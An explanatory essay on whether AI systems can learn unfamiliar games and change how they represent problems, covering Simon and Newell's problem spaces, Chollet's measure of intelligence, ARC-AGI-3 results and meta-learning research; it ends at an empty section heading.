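# Whether machines can learn new games and change how they represent a problem, compared with people

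## What it means to learn a new game and to change a problem space

Learning an unfamiliar game means working out its objects, rules and aim, and then finding moves that achieve the aim. People do this often and with little instruction. They try something, watch what happens, guess the aim, and sometimes discover that they need a more helpful way of looking at the game. Psychologists study this as part of problem solving. Researchers in artificial intelligence study it because a new game is a fairly clean test of whether a machine can learn something nobody prepared it for.

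Researchers disagree about how far machines can now learn new games and change how they represent a problem. Some hold that machines can do only what their training covers. Others hold that training can itself teach a machine to learn, and some argue that human generality is also limited, which the comparison with machines tends to hide. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as "new" and what it means to see a problem differently, and both ideas have fairly exact meanings.

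### Problem spaces

The standard vocabulary comes from Simon and Newell, two researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University who, from the mid-1950s, wrote computer programs meant to reproduce human thinking step by step. *Human Problem Solving*, their account of the theory as it stood in 1970, distinguishes the task environment, which is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, which is how a particular solver represents the problem in order to work on it. A problem space has states (the situations the solver can be in, including what the solver knows at that point), operators (the steps that lead from one state to another) and a goal. To solve the problem, the solver searches this space, applying operators to move from state to state, backing up when a path looks bad, and stopping at a state that meets the goal.

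One of Simon and Newell's examples is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT must be a correct sum, given that D is 5. A state is the sum with some of the letters filled in, and an operator replaces a letter with a digit. There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits. Testing them all at five a minute would take weeks, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns (5 + 5 gives T = 0 and carries a 1), fill in what they find, and move to whichever column is now easiest. Simon and Newell call a rule of thumb like this a heuristic, and they argue that human problem solving depends on such rules because people search so slowly, at roughly ten states a minute. The size of a problem space is therefore a poor guide to how hard the problem is. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle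 about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, has only 81 arrangements with four discs, and adults still find it hard.

The same task can have several problem spaces, and the choice among them can matter more than any heuristic. Simon and Newell give the example of a knockout tennis tournament with 109 entrants, where the organisers want the draw that needs the fewest matches. Searching through all possible draws is hopeless. A solver who instead counts the players left after each match sees that every match removes exactly one, so any draw takes 108 matches and no search is needed.

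### Number scrabble

Most changes of representation are less drastic than that, and a small game shows their effect more clearly. Herbert Simon devised the game in the 1960s and named it number scrabble (Waszek, 2023, *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*). The numbers from 1 to 9 lie on a table. Two players take turns picking one up, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to exactly 15 wins.

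Suppose Ana starts and takes 5. Ben takes 7. Ana takes 2, and Ben notices that 5 and 2 need an 8, so he takes it. Ana takes 4. Ben now has to check every pair in Ana's hand: 5 and 2 still need the 8, which is gone; 5 and 4 need a 6; 2 and 4 need a 9. Both the 6 and the 9 are free, but Ben can take only one. He takes the 9, Ana takes the 6, and she wins with 4 + 5 + 6. Ben made no arithmetic mistakes, and it is hard to see from the numbers where he went wrong.

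Now arrange the numbers in a magic square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Each row, column and diagonal sums to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. The game is therefore equivalent to noughts and crosses, with players marking a square by taking a number and completing a line by collecting three numbers that sum to 15.

On the board, Ana opens in the centre and Ben replies in the middle of the top edge. Ana takes the top left corner, which threatens a diagonal, and Ben blocks it at the bottom right. Ana then takes the bottom left corner, which threatens both the left-hand column and the other diagonal. Most people who have played noughts and crosses know this trap, and many can also say that Ben lost on his first move. A corner lies on three lines and the middle of an edge on only two. After an opening in the centre, a corner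 reply holds the draw, while an edge reply loses to good play. In the number game, the same advice is to answer 5 with an even number. This is correct, but almost nobody would think of it while looking for numbers that add up to 15.

The game itself has not changed, since every state and legal move in one version matches one in the other. In Waszek's reconstruction, Simon calls such versions "informationally" equivalent but "computationally" different, meaning that they contain the same facts but differ in how much work it takes to get at them. Waszek adds that this comparison holds only relative to a way of using the representations, which matters when the user is a machine. A program that stores the eight winning triples as a list and looks them up gains nothing from the magic square. The square helps people because they see lines easily, but it need not help a neural network.

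The difference can be measured in people. In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) had 90 undergraduates play disguised versions of noughts and crosses against a computer that always moved first. One version used the board, one used numbers that had to sum to 15, and one used coloured circles. To avoid losing, a student had to choose corners (or, in the number version, even numbers) on the first two moves. The students played until they had drawn ten games in a row. Those who began with the numbers needed more games than the others to get their first draw and to draw ten in a row. More of them also ended up repeating a fixed sequence of moves, apparently without realising that any even number would have worked.

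Each student then played another version without being told that the games were related. Practice on the board version gave no statistically significant advantage in the number version. With only 15 students for each order of play, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the students had just mastered the representation that makes the number game easy, and evidently that was not enough to make them use it.

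A solver who has chosen a problem space still has to search it. Some critics of Simon and Newell argued that the real problem solving is over once the space is chosen. Simon and Newell replied that, if so, people who had solved one chess problem or letter puzzle should find the second trivial, and plainly they do not.

### Building, revising and posing

"Redesigning a problem space" can refer to at least three abilities, and the evidence about machines is very different for each.

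Building a representation means working out the objects, rules and goal of an unfamiliar task from scratch. Simon and Newell admitted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural" answers about how people do this. They listed several likely sources, including experience with similar tasks and general methods held in memory, and thought that the instructions played a central part. Someone who reads the rules of number scrabble, for example, already knows what the pieces are and how to win. The task is much harder without instructions. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games that have none, and much of the later evidence comes from these games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo and a click. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to act in order to form a world model (an account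 of how each action changes the situation) and a guess about the goal.

Revising a representation means replacing a description of the problem that has failed with a different one. Ben would be doing this if, after several defeats, he stopped adding and drew the square. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, describes how this typically happens in people: they make steady progress, reach an impasse where they may stop working altogether, then think of a new option and resume the search. He explains that the solver's first perception of the problem led to a space in which no solution could be found, and that perceiving the problem afresh opens up another space. Psychologists have competing theories of how that happens, which they often test with a puzzle called the mutilated checkerboard.

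Posing a new problem means creating a question or concept that nobody supplied. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the goal. Ohlsson points out that elsewhere people have to work out for themselves what the problem is, and they can find different problems in the same situation. For example, one astronomer tries to reconcile the observations with circular orbits, while another asks what shape the orbits have. Simon posed a new problem when he invented number scrabble, but Ana and Ben don't pose one by playing it, however well they play.

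Evidence for one of these abilities is not evidence for the others. A player whose first picture of a game happens to be right never has to replace it, so a player can score well on unfamiliar games without being able to revise a picture. A player who wins at number scrabble after a friend has drawn the magic square has used a better representation without finding it. Hidden goals are the easiest case to misclassify. Inferring one is part of building a picture of the game, because a designer fixed the winning condition in advance, even though players have to decide what to aim at and ARC Prize Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities its games call for. A system might also produce a fruitful new concept in mathematics, where it has a rich notation to work in, and still do badly in a game with no instructions.

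### New to whom?

How impressive any of these feats is depends on how much the solver had seen before. A learning machine gets its skill from examples, and its training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each kind occurs. Out-of-distribution generalisation is performing well on cases that differ in kind from those examples. If a program that has learned noughts and crosses from a million games meets a position it has never seen, handling it is not out-of-distribution generalisation, because the position is of the same kind as those it learned from.

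It would be harder to say whether number scrabble is out of distribution for that program. The game is well outside the training distribution if it is described in terms of digits and sums, but inside it if it is described in terms of lines on a grid. Whether something is out of distribution always depends on how the cases are described, which is one reason people can disagree about whether the same test was new.

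The most widely used scale of generalisation comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The lowest level is no generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible continuation is at this level, because it faces no uncertainty and so has nothing to generalise to. Local generalisation is handling new examples of a known task, such as sorting unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Chollet calls people "general" only relative to tasks that fit within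 human experience, and he does not think a machine that can master any task is a reasonable goal.

On Chollet's scale, new levels of a video game test only local generalisation if they come from the same generator as the practice levels, however different they look on screen.

Chollet also distinguishes between tasks that are new to a system and tasks that are new to its developers. System-centric generalisation requires only that the system has not met the situation before, while developer-aware generalisation requires that its developers have not met it either. Developers can put their own knowledge into a machine, and a test that ignores this credits the machine with their work. A program that Simon and Newell describe shows the problem. In 1965 Tom Williams, a doctoral student, wrote software that could read simplified rules for a card or board game and then play it legally, if not well.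 A particular game might be new to the program, but Williams had already given it general information about cards, hands, boards and moves, which prepared it for games of roughly that sort. The same question arises today when a company trains a model on thousands of generated practice games that resemble a test. Chollet applies the distinction to people as well, treating evolution as the developer, since people today cope with situations that their ancestors never faced. His formal measure of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency, goes further by weighing the skill a system gains against its prior knowledge and experience.

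### The machines in question

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future, often over very many attempts at the same game.

A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use those weights stay fixed, so anything the model learns about a new game has to come from the text or images it is given. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This further training usually uses tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

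To play a game, a model has to act many times and see the result of each action. A system that works this way is called an agent. The software around the model, called its harness, feeds it observations, stores its memory and gives it tools. Even a minimal harness involves choices. In the instructions it used in spring 2026, ARC Prize Foundation told the model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and that its whole reply would be available to it on the next turn, so it could leave itself notes. A more elaborate harness might keep a full record of the game, let the model write and run programs, or include strategy advice from a person who has played similar games. If the harness includes such advice, some of the credit for a win belongs to that person.

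## The view that machines reach only as far as their training

People can put their own knowledge into a machine through advice in the harness, but they put in much more through training. Some researchers think training accounts for nearly everything machines can do. On this view, a machine does well where its developers gave it enough examples or built-in knowledge and badly elsewhere, while a person can learn an unfamiliar task. The best-known researchers who hold some version of this view are Chollet, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

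### Buying skill

Chollet explains the problem using chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, and evolution did not prepare people for it in particular, so a person who plays well must have learned the game with abilities that would also serve for many other things. Good chess is therefore a reasonable sign of intelligence in a person, but not in a program, whose skill may come from its programmers' intelligence or from more practice games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. With unlimited data or unlimited built-in knowledge, a developer can reach any level of skill at a given task, and that skill is no evidence of how the system would cope with a different one.

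Chollet distinguishes intelligence, which is a process, from its products, such as a chess program that researchers used their intelligence to make. He concludes that no single skill can show that a machine is intelligent, except the skill of learning a wide range of new tasks. People who work on AI sometimes complain that sceptics stop counting each skill as intelligence once a machine masters it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the process with its product.

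Brenden Lake and colleagues made the complaint about practice before Chollet did, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They discussed Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A well-known reinforcement learner had trained on about 924 hours of play, while the human player in the comparison had practised for about two hours. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to start with a basic grasp of physics and of other minds, and to build causal models of what they saw.

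### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his definition is:

intelligence = the average, over a set of tasks, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version also weights each task by how much we value it, and gives a lower score to a system that reaches the required skill level only some of the time. Chollet defines the last three terms using the shortest computer program that performs the task at the required skill level.

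Priors are the fraction of that program that the system already contains, in some form, before it starts to practise. They include only relevant knowledge, so knowing a lot about other subjects hardly counts against a system.

Experience is the fraction that practice offers, counting at each step only relevant information the system has not yet absorbed. If a slow learner has to see the same thing ten times, that information counts ten times, so experience can total more than 1.

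Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of a task's solution that is supplied neither by what the system contained at the start nor by the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In practice, the system is shown that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits labels only points above zero "true". The test point, −0.1, is also "true", so this rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The learner had to supply the difference between the two programs itself.

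Suppose three programs learn number scrabble and end up equally good at it. The first needs 10 practice games and the second needs 100. The third also needs 10, but its developers had already trained it on thousands of games of noughts and crosses and similar puzzles. The contrast between 10 steps and 100 is Chollet's. The other figures are invented, including the assumptions that each practice game offers 3% of the solution and that final skill counts as 1.

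| Program | Practice games | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Second | 100 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Third | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The first program scores about six times as high as the second. The third plays as well as the first after the same practice, but it scores lowest because its earlier training both raises its priors and leaves it less to work out. A program that contained the whole solution from the start would score zero, however well it played.

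Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a task, and nobody knows how much of the solution to a given game is already present in a large language model. Chollet hopes mainly that the formula will guide research, and does not present it as the one definition of intelligence. To compare two learners in practice, he recommends choosing tasks that both can master, setting the standard they have to reach, making sure they start with similar knowledge, and seeing which needs less experience.

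Ensuring that players start with similar knowledge is the hard part. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves, which is a reasonable measure of experience within the game. Its designers try to limit relevant prior knowledge by making each game unlike existing ones, but the score doesn't adjust for any that remains. If the third program's earlier training happened to cover the game, it would still get the same score as the first.

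### What changed with reasoning models

In its April 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, still describes plain language models as limited to memorising patterns in their training data and interpolating between them. But it credits reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to tasks they have not seen, so the claim about training takes a different form for them.

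According to the paper, reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Programming meets both conditions, because there is a vast amount of code to read and a computer can test whether new code works. Teaching a class does not meet the second condition and may not meet the first.

Exact checks matter because companies train these models by having them attempt many problems, marking the answers with software, and strengthening the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, this teaches the model to reason about particular subjects, such as programming or algebra. The training is still specific to the task, but it now covers chains of reasoning about the task instead of the task data. The paper contrasts this with people, whose reasoning is "not bound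 by domain knowledge".

If this view is right, developers have to build generality one field at a time. Gathering the knowledge and building the automatic checks is expensive, so companies will start with the fields where it is profitable. A model could then seem general to a programmer, whose field has had a lot of this investment, and much less general to someone whose field has had none.

Mitchell reached a similar view by looking at mistakes. In *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review's summer issue, she argues that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at similar things, and that this is not true of current AI. One of her examples is a word problem about how many kiwis Oliver picks in total. He picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. Their size doesn't matter, so the answer is 190. Researchers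 at Apple found that adding irrelevant remarks like this made models substantially worse at such problems. The models they tested are now well over a year old, so the finding is better evidence of past failures than of current abilities.

The ARC Prize Foundation dislikes the phrase "jagged intelligence" because it thinks the unevenness has a simple explanation, which is that models are strong where companies have trained them to be. This claim is more useful than Mitchell's because it implies that we could predict a model's failures from its training. But companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to do this.

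Mitchell quotes a similar complaint from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued in autumn 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

### Reactions to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, people who held this view could cite leading models' scores of below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that a new OpenAI model had scored 99.9% on games withheld from the public, using a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The model's best score was 62.7% with a harness that kept only the notes it chose to write.

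ARC Prize changed its position the most. Before launching the games, it had expected action efficiency (how few moves a player needs on first meeting a game) to continue to distinguish people from machines. It thought a machine might eventually finish a game, but only after exploring much more than a person would. With the first of those harnesses, however, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now says that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to work it out and then play about as efficiently as people. It calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

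The post does not discuss the April claim about domain knowledge. According to the post, Chollet reviewed a draft, so he presumably accepts the main points, but it is the organisation's statement, not his.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the same day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and said he felt vindicated. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, in which explicit symbols stand for objects and rules. Astra's notes on the games look much like such models. One note records the lengths of several sliding mechanisms and then lists which to extend and which to shorten, in order. Marcus took this as support for his view, though he also complained that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell who should feel vindicated. Marcus was right about what was missing if OpenAI built in special machinery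 for handling symbols, but if the notation emerged from more training, the result looks better for people who thought more training would be enough.

Marcus still has other doubts. He said the key question is how robust the new ability is, and he expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called all of this very tentative. In November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he repeated that language models are unreliable, citing studies in which companies saw little return on their AI spending. Poor returns can have many causes, so they are weak evidence about whether a model can learn something new.

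Mitchell has recently studied whether a correct answer comes from understanding the rule behind it. In September, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) introduced a test based on the older ARC puzzles, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Someone who understood the rule could do more than apply it. The test covers five abilities, including writing the rule as a working program, and uses pairs that look plausible but break the rule. It also includes 50 new handmade puzzles, in case models have learned too much from the public ones. Mitchell lists a second paper on the same theme, about distinguishing performance from competence. Both papers are due to appear at a conference in December, and the work was probably well under way before Astra came out, so they are poor evidence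 of whether Astra has changed Mitchell's mind.

### Does needing knowledge mean not learning?

The claim that machines reach only as far as their training could mean that they do not really learn anything new, or that they need much more relevant knowledge than people do before they can. Chollet's formula fits the second meaning better, because it gives a number on a continuous scale with no point at which learning begins. A system with "non-zero fluid intelligence" is somewhere on that scale. ARC Prize Foundation's two conditions therefore show, at most, that reasoning models need a lot of relevant knowledge to learn something new, not that they cannot learn.

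The evidence for the two conditions also has a weakness. ARC Prize Foundation inferred them from where models succeed, but companies have concentrated their training on fields where answers can be checked exactly, and success is also easiest to demonstrate in those fields. Models may do worse elsewhere because they cannot learn there, because few companies have tried hard, or because nobody can measure their performance.

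The first condition is also hard to test, because a defender of the view can say that a model had enough knowledge if it does well in a field and too little if it does badly. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers have to estimate what the model knows before they see how it performs. Games written in private after the model's training come closest to making this possible, but people can still disagree about how much a new game resembles an earlier one.

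People, like machines, need knowledge of a field to reason about it. Nobody can do quantum physics without first learning some. People also don't always carry over what they know. The students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment mastered noughts and crosses on a board but got no clear benefit from it when they met the same game in numbers. However, people do seem able to learn what they lack from little experience, and a few minutes with a new game is often enough. They also learn to teach or run a meeting without exact feedback, although it is hard to say how well they learn it. The contrast with machines is more convincing as a claim about how much experience and feedback learning requires than as a claim that people can reason without knowledge.

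Researchers disagree about how to count a model's training. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in September 2026, the AI researcher Joscha Bach says that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. His standard is stricter than Chollet's because it includes everything the model has read. Chollet's formula includes only relevant reading, so having read the internet counts little against a model on a new game, unless the reading contained part of the solution.

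A more basic objection is that intelligence may involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". This objection matters more for claims about AGI than for whether machines can learn new games, where the dispute is over how much help and practice they need.

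The most serious difficulty for this view comes from Chollet's own treatment of people. He separates knowledge about the world, such as the assumption that objects persist, from what he calls meta-learning priors, which are assumptions and strategies that govern how we learn. He says a fair test should control for the knowledge but not the strategies, because the strategies are part of the intelligence the test is meant to measure. But if a machine acquired general strategies for learning through its training, consistency seems to require counting those as intelligence too. Chollet admits that the line between the two kinds of prior is partly subjective, since knowledge also helps people to learn. The view is therefore stronger if training gives machines mostly solutions rather than ways of finding them.

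### What the view predicts

ARC Prize's expectation about moves has already failed, at least for Astra with the more favourable harness. Someone who holds the view can reply that Astra is like the third program in the table, which needed little practice because its developers had paid for the skill beforehand. That is possible, but it needs evidence about Astra's training. Without such evidence, the same reply would be available whatever the score. Other predictions are still open to test:

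- Models should do much worse on games that differ in kind from those in their training, and the drop should be steeper for them than for people. A similar drop for both would count against the view.
- A model that has mastered one family of games should need new training before it masters another family that people find about equally hard.
- Models should lag in fields without exact checks, even those they have read a great deal about, and should continue to lag when companies make a serious effort there.
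- Models should often get a puzzle right and then fail other questions about the same rule. PotARCin tests for this directly, though people need to answer the same questions for the comparison to mean much.
- When a model's first description of a problem fails, it should tend to try variations on that description, or switch to another familiar one, and seldom build one that its training did not supply.
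- Models should rarely produce useful concepts far from anything in their training. ARC Prize Foundation wrote in April that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach, and Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI, told Musser in September that Astra still lacked a creative spark.

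## The view that training can teach a machine to learn

The main alternative to Chollet's view is that training gives machines ways of learning as well as solutions. If a system trains on enough different tasks, memorising solutions stops helping, because the next task will need a different one. A good learning procedure, in which the system tries something informative, remembers the result and changes course if necessary, helps on every task. Training that rewards success across many tasks should therefore produce such a procedure, which should then work on tasks the system has never seen. People who hold this view compare a machine's enormous amount of training to schooling rather than to practice at the game it is currently playing.

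### Practice at learning

Researchers call training of this kind meta-learning. For a program that plays games, it goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a game from a large collection.
2. Let the program make several attempts at it. Keep its record of earlier attempts in memory, but leave its weights alone.
3. Add up the rewards from all the attempts.
4. Adjust the weights so that the choices that led to a high total become more likely.
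5. Clear the memory and pick another game.

The program learns in two ways. Within a game, it learns from what is in its memory. Across games, training changes its weights so that it gets better at learning from memory. Once training is over, the weights stay fixed and the program learns only within a game.

Rewarding several attempts together gives the program a reason to explore. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, count the first attempt in full, multiply the second by 0.6 and multiply the third by 0.36. Suppose a cautious player wins 30% of the time on every attempt. A curious player spends the first attempt testing things and wins only 10% of the time, but then wins 80% of the time on each of the next two. If only the first attempt counts, the cautious player does better. Over all three attempts, the curious player's weighted total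 averages 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the cautious player.

### In-context learning as inference

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, assigned the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. This ability surprised people because OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to learn from examples.

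Xie and colleagues think it comes from predicting ordinary documents. A short biography usually moves from name to nationality to occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. It can use the same ability to work out what the examples in a prompt have in common. In symbols:

P(next | observations) = the sum, over all possible rules, of P(next | rule, observations) × P(rule | observations)

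Each rule makes a prediction, and the model weights that prediction by the rule's probability given the observations so far. By Bayes' theorem, this weight is proportional to the rule's prior probability (its probability before any observations) times the probability of those observations under the rule.

Suppose a player sees a piece, a blue block and an unlabelled button. Based on experience of other games, the player gives a 90% probability to "the button moves the piece right" and 10% to "the button moves the piece towards the block". Under either rule, there is a 5% chance that the piece will go the other way. The piece starts to the left of the block, and the first press moves it right. This was equally likely under both rules, so the probabilities don't change. The player then gets the piece to the right of the block and presses again, and it moves left.

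| | "Right" | "Towards the block" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the press | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability the rule gave to a move left | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The two multiplied | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Probability after the press | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Each number in the last row is one of the products divided by their total, 0.14. Before pressing, the player would have given a move left that same chance. The player now puts the chance of another move left at 66%. If that happens, the chance that the second rule is correct rises to 98%.

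The formula describes how to weigh evidence but not which evidence to collect. Meta-learning rewards collecting useful evidence. In this case, a better player would have gone to the far side of the block first, because a press there tells the two rules apart.

*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes a network as doing "amortized" inference: it learns the computationally demanding procedure once, in training, and then reuses it instead of writing out this sum. According to Li and Teng's *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a sufficiently powerful network that trained perfectly on sequences from many tasks would make exactly the predictions in the formula, with priors that match how often each task came up.

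Such a learner could cope with rules that were very rare in training. In the button game, each press on the far side of the block multiplies the odds of one rule over the other by 19. After five such presses, a rule that started with a probability of one in a million would be more likely than one that started out almost certain.

### Two demonstrations from 2023

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used meta-learning to train a program called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks. AdA received the goal of each task in coded form, but often had to discover the rules for what happened when objects met. For example, a sphere and a cube might turn into a different object when they came close together. In training, AdA had up to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Software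 picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA, which worked much better than picking them at random.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and 30 handmade ones. On the generated tasks, AdA's score improved with further attempts more than 80% of the time. In one handmade task, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. Trained human players also attempted the handmade tasks. Both they and AdA improved on most of these tasks, and AdA improved at least as quickly. The players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

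AdA learned new tasks quickly, but only after 100 billion steps of training. Even at 30 steps a second, that would take a person more than a century. The handmade tasks also used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks. In one task that people could solve but AdA couldn't, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which very rarely came up in training. Variety helped, since networks of the same size scored higher after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million.

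The other demonstration was about language. Critics of neural networks had argued since the 1980s that the networks could not reliably combine familiar parts in new ways, as a child who learns "skip" can then understand "skip backwards". Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this with an invented language whose words stand for patterns of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "lug" means blue, and "kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. The researchers gave 25 people 14 examples, then asked them to interpret ten new phrases.

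The network had only about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules, and then had to learn the test language with its weights fixed, from the same 14 examples that people were given. Its answers were exactly right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for people. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the network was right 77.8% of the time and people 72.5%.

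The match is close partly because Lake and Baroni included typical human mistakes in the training, at about the rate people made them. A comparison with the same type of network after ordinary training is more telling. On a standard test of combining a new verb with familiar words, that network was wrong 99% of the time, while the one that had practised learning was wrong 0.2% of the time.

But the meta-trained network got every answer wrong on tests that required longer outputs or new, more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new task is like the training tasks, even if the individual questions are unlike the examples given, but that it will not by itself enable a standard network to generalize beyond such tasks. Lake had complained in 2017 about how much practice machines needed to play Frostbite, and his later work with Baroni helped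 to show that training can teach a machine to learn within these limits.

### Language models that learn from their own attempts

Language models start with far more knowledge than AdA had, so researchers have since tried adding meta-learning to them. Jiang and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, by giving it three attempts at each task and having it write a short reflection after each failure. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, this method raised success rates by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated online shop. But these tests used the kinds of task the model had practised in training.

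Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, went further by testing a model on different games. They trained it on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, then gave it three attempts at each of 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind, in which a player deduces a hidden sequence. These are the success rates on the third attempt for a model with 8 billion weights:

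| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None of the extra training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| Meta-learning | 55% | 59% |

Both kinds of extra training used the same five games, but the ordinary kind rewarded each attempt separately. The gap between the last two rows is therefore good evidence that the model learned something about using earlier attempts. A version with 14 billion weights matched GPT-5.2, a much more capable general model from OpenAI.

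The games were not entirely new, though. Mastermind is a lot like Wordle, because in both the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on each guess. Mazes and Mastermind are also well known, so the underlying model's training data very probably included descriptions of them. The maze instructions also stated the goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that training can teach a model to gather and use information than that it can teach one to build a representation from scratch.

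Other results suggest that this kind of learning carries over to somewhat different tasks. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a meta-trained language model adapted well to opponents it had not faced in training. On a set of simulated robot tasks, *METTA* (2026) reports success rates up to about 40 points higher than those of other methods on kinds of task left out of training. But a method can beat others by a wide margin and still not work well. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used the same set of tasks, found that entirely new tasks remained hard for every method it tested, although more varied training helped.

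### Learning to reason

Companies train reasoning models by rewarding reasoning that leads to correct answers, which has a similar structure to meta-learning, though few companies call it that. Because each problem is different, remembering the last answer is less useful than general methods such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a mistake. The model's written reasoning serves as a memory in which it can try an idea, find that it fails and try another. Jiang and colleagues make the connection explicitly. They see meta-learning as a way of training a model to make better use of extra computation on a new problem.

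ARC Prize Foundation thinks that what models learn this way is tied to particular subjects. The alternative view is that the subjects serve as practice, and that much of what a model learns from them will transfer to others. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models are now useful in many other fields. That is some evidence of transfer, but companies have also added training in many other fields, and outsiders can't easily separate its effects from those of transfer.

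Reasoning also differs from learning a game. A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, while a player of an unfamiliar game has to act to get information. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got better results in the maze, but unlike the meta-trained model, it did not keep improving from one attempt to the next. Practice at solving problems doesn't automatically teach a small model to learn from its attempts. It might teach a much larger model to do so, which is one possible explanation of GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

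### Patel's change of mind

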